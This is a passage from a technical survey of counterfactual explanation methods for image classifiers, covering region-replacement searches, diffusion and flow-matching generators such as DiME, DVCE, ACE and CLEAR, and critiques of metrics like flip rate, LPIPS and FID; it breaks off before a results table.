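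The weakest result is that the two regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In one case, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this might have been an attempt to turn the bird's shape around. Such a pair shows people which cells had the largest effect, but not how the two species differ.

### Why the body parts do not match

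A simple derivation, which does not come from any of the papers, shows why the search has so little reason to match parts. Suppose there are only two classes, and $g$ averages the $N$ cells and applies one linear layer. Write $f_i$ for cell $i$ of the query image, $f'_j$ for cell $j$ of the distractor image, and $v$ for the target class's weights minus the predicted class's weights. Replacing cell $i$ with cell $j$ then changes the target class's lead by

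$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\big(v \cdot f'_j - v \cdot f_i\big)$$

The first term depends only on the cormorant cell and the second only on the auklet cell, so the two cells can be chosen independently. With two classes, a larger lead always means a higher probability. The best edit therefore removes the cell that most favours the auklet and inserts the cell that most favours the cormorant, wherever they are and whether or not they match.

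In the earlier four-cell example, the auklet led by 3, entirely because of its beak. Suppose that in the cormorant photograph the red face favours the cormorant by 2, the beak favours it by 1, and the other cells favour neither bird. Replacing the auklet's beak with the cormorant's beak gives the cormorant a lead of 1, which changes the label. Replacing the auklet's beak with the cormorant's face gives a lead of 2, so the search selects this edit, although it describes a bird with a face in place of its beak.

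For such a network, one score for each of the 98 cells is enough to find the best edit without the search. These scores are the values in a difference map of the kind described in the previous section. The greedy search would also find the smallest possible edit, because the effects of the edits are additive.

The derivation also predicts that the choice of query cell does not depend on the distractor image, so the same cell should be chosen 100% of the time when that image is changed. The measured figure was 78%, which suggests that the simple case is only a rough guide to VGG-16. VGG-16 has several layers after the grid, so a cell's effect can depend on its position and on the other cells. An edit can also affect the scores of all 200 species.

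### Rewarding a match

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, changed the search so that it prefers to exchange similar parts. They run a second network, $u$, on both photographs. It produces a vector for each cell, and they compare these vectors to estimate how likely it is that cell $j$ of the distractor image shows the same part as cell $i$ of the query image:

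$$\mathcal{L}_s(i,j) = \frac{\exp\big(u(I)_i \cdot u(I')_j / \tau\big)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\big(u(I)_i \cdot u(I')_{j'} / \tau\big)}$$

The constant $\tau$, which they set to 0.1, controls how strongly the estimate favours the closest match. The search then maximises $\log g_{c'} + \lambda \log \mathcal{L}_s$, where $g_{c'}$ is now the target class's probability and $\lambda = 0.4$ sets the weight of this semantic-consistency term. A mismatched pair can still be chosen if it raises the probability enough. When they instead allowed exchanges only within groups of similar cells, the average number of edits rose from 6.8 to 9.3 and, surprisingly, fewer parts matched.

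The classifier's own feature map works badly as $u$. Vandenhende and colleagues explain that a bird classifier learns to separate different types of beak, whereas the matching needs a network that groups beaks together. With one distractor image, the classifier's features raised the same-part rate only from 8.3% to 10.1%. DeepCluster, a network trained on ordinary photographs without labels, raised it to 22.0%, almost matching the 22.2% reached by a network trained on the marked bird parts.

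They also search several photographs of the target species at once, because the most useful part might be hidden, turned away or outside the frame in any single one. This adds many more candidates, so they first rank all pairs of cells by similarity and run $g$ only on the top 10%. Comparing two vectors takes much less computation than running $g$.

They tested these changes on CUB with VGG-16:

| Version of the search | Same part | Average number of edits | Seconds per explanation |
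|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one distractor image | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With semantic term | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several distractor images | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both and the filter | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The full method raised the same-part rate from 8.3% to 35.3% and reduced the number of edits from 5.5 to 3.9. The reduction came entirely from the additional photographs. The semantic term alone increased the number of edits, because it steers the search away from the exchanges that affect the classifier most. On photographs of dogs, the full method raised the same-part rate from 3.7% to 16.4% but needed slightly more edits than the original (6.6 against 6.3).

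The order-of-magnitude speedup that Vandenhende and colleagues report over a competing method holds only when both methods search several photographs. Filtering cut their own method's time from 10.82 seconds to 1.15, but the original search, with one photograph, took 0.81. A stricter filter, which kept only the top 1% of pairs, did better than the original search on every measure in the table. It took 0.18 seconds per explanation, with 4.8 edits and a same-part rate of 34.1%.

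Vandenhende and colleagues also report lower figures for the original method than Goyal and colleagues did. The same-part rate is 8.3% instead of 20%, and only 55% of the regions contain a marked part, whereas Goyal and colleagues found that 75% to 80% were near one. The choice of species pairs explains almost none of this. Vandenhende and colleagues pair each species with the one that the classifier most often confuses it with, while Goyal and colleagues chose pairs using lists of the birds' attributes, but switching to attributes raised the same-part rate only to 8.6%.

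The scoring probably matters more. Vandenhende and colleagues assign each marked point to only one cell. If a wing stretches over two cells and the search picks the one without the point, the pair counts as a mismatch. They also chose distractor images at random, whereas Goyal and colleagues chose some in which the two birds had similar poses. The rise from 8.3% to 35.3% was measured under the same rules, so those two figures can be compared with each other, but neither can be compared with the original 20%.

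Vandenhende and colleagues argue that the explanations remain faithful because $u$ does not influence the classifier's predictions. This is true of the score for each edited feature map, but $u$ does influence which edit people see. If the explanation shows a beak replacing a beak, the match is due in large part to $u$, so it does not show that the classifier itself compares beaks with beaks.

Matching parts also make it possible to put the difference into words. For a sacred kingfisher and a stork-billed kingfisher, the regions differed in the colours of both the beak and the forehead, and the software reported that the beak's colour mattered most. To do this, Vandenhende and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise 77 attributes, such as "hooked beak", from the same features that the bird classifier uses. They then expressed the bird classifier's weights as a combination of the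 attribute classifiers' weights, and looked for the attribute whose contribution differed most between the two regions. The top attribute was one that truly separated the two species 74.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% when they started from the regions that the original search had chosen. "Truly" means according to people's descriptions of the birds, so this too is a test of plausibility. (Both research groups also used their explanations to teach people to tell birds apart, with results described in a later section.)

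### Later replacement methods

Recent methods mostly try to narrow the search further. In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation and Auto-Adaptive Region*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) outline the animal in each photograph with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and consider only the cells that lie on it. They then rank the cells of the query image with a LayerCAM heatmap and start the search with those that matter most for the predicted class.

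The gains over Vandenhende and colleagues are small and mixed. On birds with VGG-16, the same-part rate rose from 35.3% to 36.5% and the number of edits fell from 3.9 to 3.8. With ResNet-50, the edits fell from 3.2 to 3.0, but the same-part rate fell from 30.2% to 29.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Zhang and colleagues gave the segmentation model the marked body parts as hints and used the same marks to determine the scores.

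Restricting edits to the animal has a more serious drawback. If a network recognises auklets by the water around them, this method cannot show it, because it never tries replacing the water. The restriction therefore makes the edits look more sensible when the classifier is relying on the background. In the original search every cell is a candidate, so the finding that 97% of the regions lay on the bird is evidence about the network.

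The same researchers also adapted region replacement to misclassified images in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025). The query might be a Laysan albatross that the network labelled as a frigatebird, and the target class is the correct species. The method weakens the feature map around each cell in turn and measures how much the prediction drops. It then takes the cell that caused the largest drop and replaces it with an important cell from one of 20 correctly classified photographs. The replacement should resemble the old cell and raise the correct species' probability. The process repeats until the network labels the image correctly, for up to 100 rounds.

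Zhang and colleagues call the drop an approximate Shapley value, but it is occlusion applied to the feature map, because the method weakens one cell at a time and leaves the rest intact. Like occlusion, it can underestimate the importance of regions that can substitute for each other, so it may start with a less important cell.

Other researchers do not use a distractor image. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision* (2025) finds directions in a network's feature space that correspond to concepts such as "road" or "building". Adding or subtracting a direction inserts or removes the concept at chosen cells. In one example, a scene classifier labelled a photograph "driveway" with 69% confidence. Replacing the road with a building changed the label to "apartment building", and replacing the building with an aeroplane changed it to "runway".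 In both cases, removing the old concept without adding a new one did not change the label, so a map based only on removal could have missed the importance of the replacement. However, this is a single example, and the "apartment building" label had a confidence of only 22%.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, edit pixels instead of features. They start with a scan that the classifier labels healthy and find the most similar scan that it labels diseased. A tool called ReX has already identified a small set of pixels in the diseased scan that is enough to produce the "diseased" label when everything else is blank. In the stricter version, hiding those pixels must also remove the label. The method then marks a rectangle in the healthy scan and moves the brightness of each pixel in it, step by step, towards the nearest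 brightness in the set of pixels from the diseased scan. If this doesn't change the label, it tries a larger rectangle.

The stricter version changed the label for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 photographs of skin lesions, within set limits on how different the image could look. A cruder form of region replacement, pasting the whole set of pixels directly into the healthy image, changed the label of more skin photographs when larger changes were allowed. But it could replace the entire lesion, in which case we learn little about the original one.

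Kelly and colleagues criticise the original region-replacement method because its search selects content that is "not tied to features that are known to be causally responsible". They say it therefore remains unclear why an edit succeeds. This criticism seems only half right. Goyal and colleagues make every replacement and measure its effect, which is good evidence that the replacement caused the change, but it remains unclear which property of the region was responsible. Kelly and colleagues have the same problem, since they transfer brightness values without the shapes those values formed in the other scan. They accept that an edit may be medically meaningless because they aim to expose such weaknesses in the classifier.

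Their method does have one clear advantage. The edited scan is an actual image, and the whole network processes it.

### The claim of being "faithful by design"

Goyal and colleagues describe their explanations as "faithful by design" because they come directly from the classifier, unlike the sentences of Hendricks and colleagues, which come from a separate model. Vandenhende and colleagues repeat the claim. It is partly correct, because if the explanation is that exchanging cells raises the cormorant's probability from 5% to 40%, then $g$ does give those two outputs for those two feature maps. A plain Grad-CAM map provides no prediction that is as easy to check.

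However, Goyal and colleagues present the explanation to readers as a claim that if the auklet had a beak that looked like the one outlined in the cormorant photograph, the network's output would shift towards cormorant. That claim is about images and the whole network, but the experiment tested only $g$.

The greedy search also does not guarantee that it finds the fewest edits that would change the label. Suppose that replacing both the beak and the crest would change the label, but replacing either one alone has almost no effect. If replacing the wing helps a little, the search starts with the wing and may need three edits instead of two. Vandenhende and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest searching for several replacements at once. The published averages, such as 5.3 edits for similar birds, are therefore upper limits on the smallest number of cells that would have to change.

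The outlined regions are also only approximate. A cell's receptive field, the area of the photograph that can affect it, is much larger than the 32-pixel square the cell corresponds to. According to Vandenhende and colleagues, it is 212 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 299 in ResNet-50, although the photographs are only 224 pixels wide. Pixels near the middle of the receptive field usually have the most influence, so a small box is a reasonable summary. But a cell at the cormorant's beak can also carry information about its neck or the cliff behind it.

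Cutting the network at an earlier layer gives smaller receptive fields, but it can also change the number of edits needed. When Vandenhende and colleagues moved the cut in ResNet-50 back by two blocks of layers, the average number of edits on the bird photographs fell from 8.0 to 3.2, even though the classifier was the same. The method therefore gives no single measure of how much an image would have to change, because the result depends on where the researcher divides $f$ from $g$.

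Vision transformers make the problem worse because their patches exchange information. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, trained simple classifiers to predict the attributes of a bird's parts from the features of one part at a time. Features at the wing predicted attributes of the head almost as well as features at the head did, and vice versa. Some of this could be legitimate, because head and wing colours go together in many species, so Aniraj and colleagues also computed features from each part in isolation. They found that much of the information had leaked in from the rest of the bird. Copying a "beak" cell between two photographs in such a network may therefore also transfer a good deal of information about the rest of the bird.

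The same overlap means that the edited feature map may not correspond to any possible image. The method never constructs the image $I^*$ that appears in the notation $f(I^*)$. Neighbouring cells in VGG-16 are 32 pixels apart, so away from the edges of the photograph their receptive fields overlap by about 85%. Neighbouring cells in the feature map of a real photograph therefore have to be consistent with each other. There may be no arrangement of pixels that produces a cormorant cell surrounded by auklet cells, and $g$ was not trained on such combinations.

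Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common ways of editing a network's inner values often produce patterns of values outside the normal range. They distinguish harmless cases, in which the later layers ignore the unusual part, from "pernicious" ones, in which it activates normally inactive pathways. The change in probability alone is not enough to tell whether a given exchange is harmless or pernicious. The search may select pernicious exchanges more often, because it tries thousands of combinations and keeps the one with the most extreme effect.

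The pictures that accompany the explanations do not settle this, because Goyal and colleagues pasted the region from one photograph onto the other only to show what the edit might look like. Running the network on these composites would be a more direct test, although the visible edges of the pasted region could also affect the result.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, come close to such a test. They used a vision transformer that divides each bird into about six parts, scores each part and adds up the scores. In 1,040 edits, they replaced one part of a correctly classified bird with the same part of a bird from the species the network ranked second. They forecast each result by taking the new part's score from its original photograph, much as Goyal and colleagues copy finished cells. Then they inserted the part before the layers that exchange information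 between patches and ran the network on the mixed bird.

The forecast matched the network's decision 84% of the time, but always forecasting "no change" could have been right up to 94% of the time, because the label changed to the second species in only 5.7% of the edits. The errors arose because the part's score changed with its surroundings. Once the network had processed the inserted part together with the rest of the original bird, the part still favoured the original species in 86% of the edits. For this network, copying finished features greatly exaggerates the new part's effect. The exaggeration may be smaller in convolutional networks such as VGG-16, which Tomczyk and colleagues did not test in this way.

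To solve this, they build a different classifier, whose network processes each part separately. Some additional scores depend on pairs of parts, but only on the two parts in each pair. When they repeated the part replacements on this network, using the scores for single parts, the forecast was right every time, as the design guarantees. The restriction lowered the network's accuracy in classifying birds only slightly, from 92.6% to 91.9%.

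In a separate trial of this classifier on 60 photographs, replacing one part of the bird with the same part from the classifier's second-choice species changed the label to that species in 14% of cases, while removing a part changed the label in only 2%. Some replacements gave the kind of explanation that Goyal and colleagues were looking for. For instance, the classifier labelled a Brewer's blackbird as a red-winged blackbird when it was given a red-winged blackbird's wing.

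This comes closer to being faithful by design, but it cannot explain an existing classifier. The guarantee also depends on fixed boundaries between the parts, and the software draws those boundaries using the whole photograph. When Tomczyk and colleagues blanked out a part and let the software redraw the boundaries, the correlation between each part's stated contribution and the effect of removing it fell from 0.93 to 0.62.

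## Generating a counterfactual image

Most region-replacement methods produce only an edited feature map. Methods that use a generator produce a complete image, which the whole network can classify and a person can compare with the query image. The generator also helps keep the search away from adversarial examples.

### Early generators

FIDO-CA, by Chang and colleagues, looks for a small region that changes the classifier's output when replaced with generated content. That content does not depend on the target class, so the result may show that the auklet's beak mattered, but it will not show what a cormorant's beak looks like.

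Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) in *Explaining in Style*. In a GAN, one network generates images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Their system, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN with many internal settings. Some of these settings each control a single visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils. StylEx moves each setting up and down on many images and keeps the one that raises the target class's logit most on average. It then sets aside the images this change explains and repeats the search on the rest.

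An ordinary GAN may leave out details that the classifier relies on. Lang and colleagues therefore gave their generator the classifier's output during training, and penalised the generator if the classifier scored the redrawn image differently from the original. Changing up to ten of the generator's settings could then change the label of every retinal scan, whereas a generator trained without this step drew only healthy retinas and never changed a label. Up to ten changes were also enough to relabel 91% of leaf photographs, but only 25% of cat and dog photographs, which differ in many more ways.

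The drawback is that every new classifier needs a new GAN. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, considered this too computationally demanding for comparing several large classifiers. A diffusion model needs training only once for each kind of image and can then help explain many classifiers.

### Adding noise and removing it under guidance

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. The noise comes in $T$ steps, and a formula gives the noisy image at any step $t$ directly:

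$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the query image, $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the noisy image is 0.8 times the query image plus 0.6 times the noise.

To go back one step, the model takes $x_t$ and predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The software then draws $x_{t-1}$ at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. Starting from pure noise produces a new picture. To make a counterfactual, the software adds noise to the original image only part of the way, so that the pose and background mostly stay the same while the details are lost and must be redrawn. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced this approach with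 a method called DiME, which starts from step 60 of 200. DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, starts from step 100 of 200.

Left alone, the model would probably redraw something like the original bird. Classifier guidance steers it towards the target class by shifting the mean at each step:

$$\hat\mu = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c' \mid x_t)$$

In this formula, $p(c' \mid x_t)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the target class for the current image, $\nabla_{x_t}$ is the gradient with respect to every colour value in that image, and $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. The software samples the next image from a distribution centred on $\hat\mu$ instead of $\mu$.

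The formula comes from multiplying the model's normal distribution by the classifier's probability for the target class. Over a short range, the logarithm of that probability is close to a straight line. Let $g$ be its slope for one colour value $z$, and let $s$ be the strength. Multiplying a normal curve with variance $\sigma^2$ by $e^{s g z}$ moves its mean by $s\sigma^2 g$ and leaves its variance unchanged. With a mean of 0.50, a variance of 0.01, a slope of 2 and a strength of 3, the new mean is 0.56. The variance shrinks as the image gets cleaner, so a gradient of a given size moves the image more in the early steps, when broad shapes form, than in the late ones. Augustin and colleagues warn that it can be hard to verify that the logarithm is close enough to a straight line.

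Both methods also subtract the gradient of the picture's distance from the query image, so that the picture doesn't drift too far. DVCE measures this distance as the sum of absolute pixel differences, which favours a few concentrated changes. It also rescales the classifier and distance gradients to the same length before weighting them. This lets it use the same two weights for every image and classifier, whereas an earlier image-editing method, Blended Diffusion, needed separate tuning for each picture.

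### Classifying a predicted clean image

The guidance formula assumes that the classifier gives sensible gradients for noisy images, but most classifiers are trained only on clean ones. Jeanneret and colleagues measured the effect on a small set of face photographs. When they took gradients directly from the noisy images, the label changed 19.7% of the time, not much more than the 8.6% with no guidance. When they instead classified a clean version of each noisy image, the label changed 97.9% of the time.

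DiME obtains the clean version by running the denoising to the end before every guided step. Starting from step 60, this takes 60 runs of the diffusion model for the first guided step, 59 for the second, and so on, or about 1,800 runs for one explanation. Passing the gradient back through these runs would need too much memory, so DiME takes the gradient at the clean image and divides it by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, an approximation based on the formula for adding noise.

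DVCE estimates the clean image in a single run by solving the noise formula for $x$:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise in the image. This takes far less computation, although the estimate is blurry while there is still a lot of noise. FastDiME, which Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) presented in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, speeds up DiME with a similar shortcut.

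### Borrowing gradients from a robust classifier

Guidance can produce adversarial examples even with clean estimates. When Augustin and colleagues guided the diffusion with a Swin Transformer, an accurate classifier of everyday photographs, a picture of a ladybird hardly changed, but the classifier labelled it "weevil" with 99% confidence.

A robust classifier is trained on adversarial examples until small changes to an image no longer cause it to make errors. Its gradients tend to form visible shapes and colours, but it is usually less accurate than an ordinary classifier, so people seldom use it in practice. DVCE's cone projection uses the robust classifier's gradients to explain an ordinary classifier.

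Write $g$ for the gradient of the classifier that needs explaining and $r$ for the robust classifier's gradient, both for the target class. If the angle between them is at most 30°, DVCE follows $r$. Otherwise, it tilts $r$ towards $g$ until the angle is exactly 30°:

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\,\frac{g}{\|g\|} + \sin 30^\circ\,\frac{r_\perp}{\|r_\perp\|}$$

where $r_\perp$ is the part of $r$ at right angles to $g$. All directions within 30° of $g$ form a cone, which gives the technique its name. A small step along $u$ still raises the log probability that the original classifier gives the target class, at 87% of the fastest possible rate.

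The tilting happens almost every time. Schrodi, Farid and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, measured the angle at 100 steps for each of 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in almost 98% of cases. They conclude that the changes in a DVCE image can't be attributed to the original classifier alone. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, say that the robust gradient dominates when this happens. The formula doesn't support that, since $g$ has a weight of 0.87 and the robust part only 0.5. But if most of $g$ is speckle, the diffusion model will remove it, and the visible changes may come mainly from the robust classifier. If that classifier recognises cormorants by their beaks, DVCE might draw a cormorant's beak even when the original classifier relies on the water.

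### Attacking the classifier through a filter

ACE, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) introduced in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, doesn't need a robust classifier. It runs an ordinary adversarial attack, but passes each candidate image through a diffusion model before classifying it:

$$\min_{x'}\; L\big(F_\tau(x'),\, c'\big) + \lambda\, d(x', x)$$

The filter $F_\tau$ adds a little noise to the candidate $x'$ and then removes it, typically in 5 steps. The loss $L$ is low when the classifier gives the filtered image the target label, and $\lambda$ weights the distance from the query image. The filter removes faint speckle, so the attack has to make larger, more coherent changes. The steps are few enough that the software can pass the gradient back through all of them.

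The filter also alters features unrelated to the label, such as a person's hair. ACE therefore marks the areas that changed most and repeats the denoising, resetting everything outside those areas to the query image at each step. One explanation takes about 500 runs of the diffusion model.

ACE's images suggested that one classifier associated smiling with high cheekbones and red cheeks, and old age with frowning. Jeanneret and colleagues checked this with real photographs. When a person frowned, the label changed from "young" to "old". The classifier also labelled someone with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and red make-up raised its confidence. The check used only a few photographs, but none were generated, so the results are direct evidence about the classifier.

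ACE worked less well on the more varied images in ImageNet. When turning zebras into sorrel horses or the reverse, one version changed the label only 47% of the time, and another 81%.

Bender and colleagues argue that filtering is not enough, because a classifier's output also has small, accidental fluctuations among realistic images. Their smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) first trains a copy of the classifier to imitate the original on blended and adversarially altered images. The copy has smoother activation functions, so its gradients should follow the classifier's broad trends.

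Each step of the search moves the image along the copy's gradient, which passes through a diffusion filter as in ACE. SCE then restores the areas that don't need to change, which ACE does only at the end. After each step it runs the original classifier and stops once the output has moved far enough towards the target class. To find another counterfactual, it restarts from the query image with a lock that blocks the changes it has already used. If the first counterfactual removed a person's bow tie, the next one must keep the tie and might remove the hat. Most images yield only one or two distinct counterfactuals.

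Bender and colleagues tested SCE on computer-drawn squares. The label depended on the square's brightness, but the classifier had learned to use the brightness of the background. SCE changed the label of every image, compared with 32% for DiME and 3% for ACE. Without the smoothed copy, SCE changed 2%. But on microscope images of tissue, SCE changed the label 53% of the time, compared with 93% for DiME.

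The four methods differ as follows:

| Method | What keeps the image realistic | What keeps the change small | What yields more than one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Guided denoising | Starting from partial noise; penalties on perceptual and pixel differences | Random noise |
| DVCE | Guided denoising; gradients from a robust classifier | Starting from partial noise; penalty on pixel differences | Random noise |
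| ACE | Diffusion filter in front of the classifier | Distance penalty; restoring unmarked areas at the end | Random noise |
| SCE | Diffusion filter; smoothed copy of the classifier | Pixel penalty; restoring unmarked areas at every step | A lock on earlier changes |

### Working on compressed images

Latent diffusion saves computation by adding and removing noise in a version of the image compressed by an autoencoder. However, compressing and rebuilding an image slightly alters even the parts outside the intended edit.

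Schrodi and colleagues do without the robust classifier. They compare the gradient of the classifier being explained with the diffusion model's associations for the target class, patch by patch, and filter out the parts that don't match. This should remove speckle, but it could also remove evidence of a shortcut. If the diffusion model doesn't associate cormorants with cliffs, the filter may discard the part of the gradient that would have shown that the classifier relies on cliffs.

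Luu and colleagues use a heatmap to choose a small region before editing. To protect the background, they also adjust the autoencoder for each image, which takes extra time. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's gradients to choose the regions during generation, but works on the pixels of the full-size image.

### Flow matching

Flow matching replaces the random denoising steps with a smooth path. During training, the software picks a starting point $x_0$, usually pure noise, and a real image $x_1$, and mixes them as $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, with $t$ now running from 0 to 1. A network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ from the mixture. To generate an image, the software starts at $t = 0$ and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction.

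Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, condition this velocity on the classifier's label. They start from a compressed query image and follow the path backwards under the predicted class, which removes information about the class but should keep the rest, such as a person's handwriting style. They then follow it forwards under the target class. The method needs the classifier's labels but not its gradients, so it works even when a group of human annotators supplies the labels. Their datasets include one from astrophysics.

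LeapFactual tries to move past the classifier's boundary between two classes and reach images that actually belong to the target class. These images can be useful as new training data. But if a small change to the background would have been enough for the classifier to label the image "cormorant", a counterfactual image of a perfect cormorant does not show this.

CLEAR, from Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, starts from a mixture of 60% compressed query image and 40% noise and takes 20 steps. At each one, it compares the classifier's push $h$ with the flow's velocity $v$. If they point in partly opposite directions, it splits the push into a part $h_\parallel$ along the velocity and a part $h_\perp$ at right angles to it, and weakens only the first:

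$$\hat h = h_\perp + (1-\beta)\,h_\parallel, \qquad \beta = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{-\cos(h, v)}{0.5}\right)$$

When the cosine of the angle is −0.25, $\beta$ is 0.5, so half of the opposing part remains. Zeng and colleagues tested CLEAR on smiling and age in photographs of faces, and on three pairs of ImageNet classes. On the smiling task, removing all of the opposing part lowered the share of changed labels from 99.6% to 95.6%. Keeping all of it raised the average number of changed facial attributes from 1.3 to 2.2.

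CLEAR is 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58 times faster than DiME. It edits only the regions with the highest Grad-CAM scores for the target class and copies every other pixel from the query image. Its explanations therefore can't show the effect of a region that Grad-CAM missed.

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) uses no noise. During training, it pairs each image with a similar one from another class, such as a deer with a horse in a similar pose. The network learns the path between them, with an extra penalty if the classifier doesn't give the target label near the end. On MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, CounterFlow changed the label at least 99.6% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 900 times less computation than FastDiME.

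However, the results suggest that CounterFlow's images depend more on the data than on the classifier. Without the classifier's penalty, the labels of the small photographs still changed 69% of the time. When Sevellec and colleagues damaged the classifier by leaving out a preprocessing step, its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.3%, but the scores for the counterfactuals barely changed. The label also tended to change early along the path, so much of the remaining change wasn't needed to explain the classification and mostly made the picture a better example of the target class.

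### Flip rate, LPIPS and FID

The flip rate is the share of attempts in which the classifier gives the new image the target label. It measures how often the search succeeds, but adversarial examples also count as successes.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two images look. It runs both through a network trained on photographs and adds up the differences between their feature maps at several layers, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0. Researchers want a low score between a counterfactual and its query image, but a high score between several counterfactuals for the same image, since that suggests variety. DiME scored 0.213 on this second measure and ACE scored 0.110. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that some of DiME's variety comes from changes to the background, so a higher score does not necessarily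 mean that a method has found more reasons for the classifier's decision.

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network called Inception turns every image into a list of numbers, and the score compares the averages $m$ and the covariances $C$ (how the numbers vary together) of the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\Big(C_1 + C_2 - 2\,(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

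Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A low FID means the generated images, as a group, resemble the real ones.

Computing the FID against the photographs that the counterfactuals came from favours methods that barely change the query image, because they leave most of its pixels real. In CLEAR, copying the unedited pixels back from the query image improved the FID from 3.52 to 2.18. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore also compare the counterfactuals with other photographs. For an age classifier, one version of ACE had a better ordinary FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7), but DiME was slightly better on the stricter comparison (27.8 against 28.2).

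People's judgments of realism may also differ from FID rankings. Blended Diffusion had a worse FID than DVCE (27.9 against 17.6), but 20 participants judged 52% of its images realistic, compared with 35% of DVCE's. Augustin and colleagues explain that participants could call an image realistic even if it didn't show the target class.

Another common score counts how many attributes of a face have changed, and treats fewer as better. Jeanneret and colleagues criticise it because a classifier may rely on several correlated attributes. If a smile classifier also uses make-up, a faithful counterfactual should change both, but doing so worsens its score. They propose comparing the changes with the correlations between labels in the dataset, but attributes that are correlated in the data may not be the ones the classifier uses.

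A method could do well on flip rate, LPIPS and FID while giving the wrong explanation. Suppose a classifier separates auklets from cormorants by the water behind them. A generator draws a realistic cormorant beak on the auklet and also adds a faint speckle that changes the label. The flip counts as a success, the LPIPS distance is small, and the FID is low because the picture looks real. Someone comparing the two images would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the beak.

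Bender and colleagues looked for this hidden speckle. They trained a new copy of each classifier from a different random start and counted how many of the successful counterfactuals also changed the copy's label. A change that exploits an accident of one network's weights should usually fail on the copy. In one test, they added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that it correlated with smiling. DiME changed the original classifier's label 88.5% of the time, but only 12.4% of those images also changed the copy's label. SCE changed the original's label 94% of the time, and all of those images also changed the copy's label. SCE has an advantage in this test because it searches with a copy of the classifier. On photographs without the tag, ACE did better than SCE, with 98% of its successful images changing the copy's label against 93% for SCE.

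## Whether a generated counterfactual comes from the classifier or the generator

A generated counterfactual depends on at least two networks, the classifier and the generator, and the image doesn't show which one caused a given change. Kelly and colleagues object that such methods "explain one black-box model using another".

A stronger generator can make a counterfactual more realistic without making it a better explanation of the classifier. When the generator can produce almost any image, the search tends to stop at an adversarial example that means nothing to a person. A generator limited to realistic birds will produce one whatever the classifier relies on, so the image may mostly show what the generator has learned about birds.

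In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then used three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. The plain search of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that looks for images the classifier labels confidently returned something like an adversarial example. A method that searches only among images a generator can produce returned a much more plausible 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so we can't use its output to judge which one explains it best.

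### 92,400 images and an untrained network

In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) replaced hand-picked examples with a systematic test. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of six classes, such as cheetah and mashed potato, and tried to turn every photograph into each of 11 target classes. They repeated this for seven networks and four versions of the diffusion method, producing 92,400 images. The standard version is close to DVCE and includes its cone projection, which uses gradients from a robust classifier.

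The two main reported measures of success are target accuracy, which is another name for the flip rate, and oracle target accuracy, which is the share of images to which a different network, the oracle classifier, assigns the target label. Five of the networks took turns as oracles for the others, as a cheap substitute for asking people.

The main results cover one similar target for each starting class, such as leopard for cheetah and carbonara for mashed potato. The table gives the lowest and highest score from the different oracles, with the results without cone projection calculated from the changes that Väth and colleagues report:

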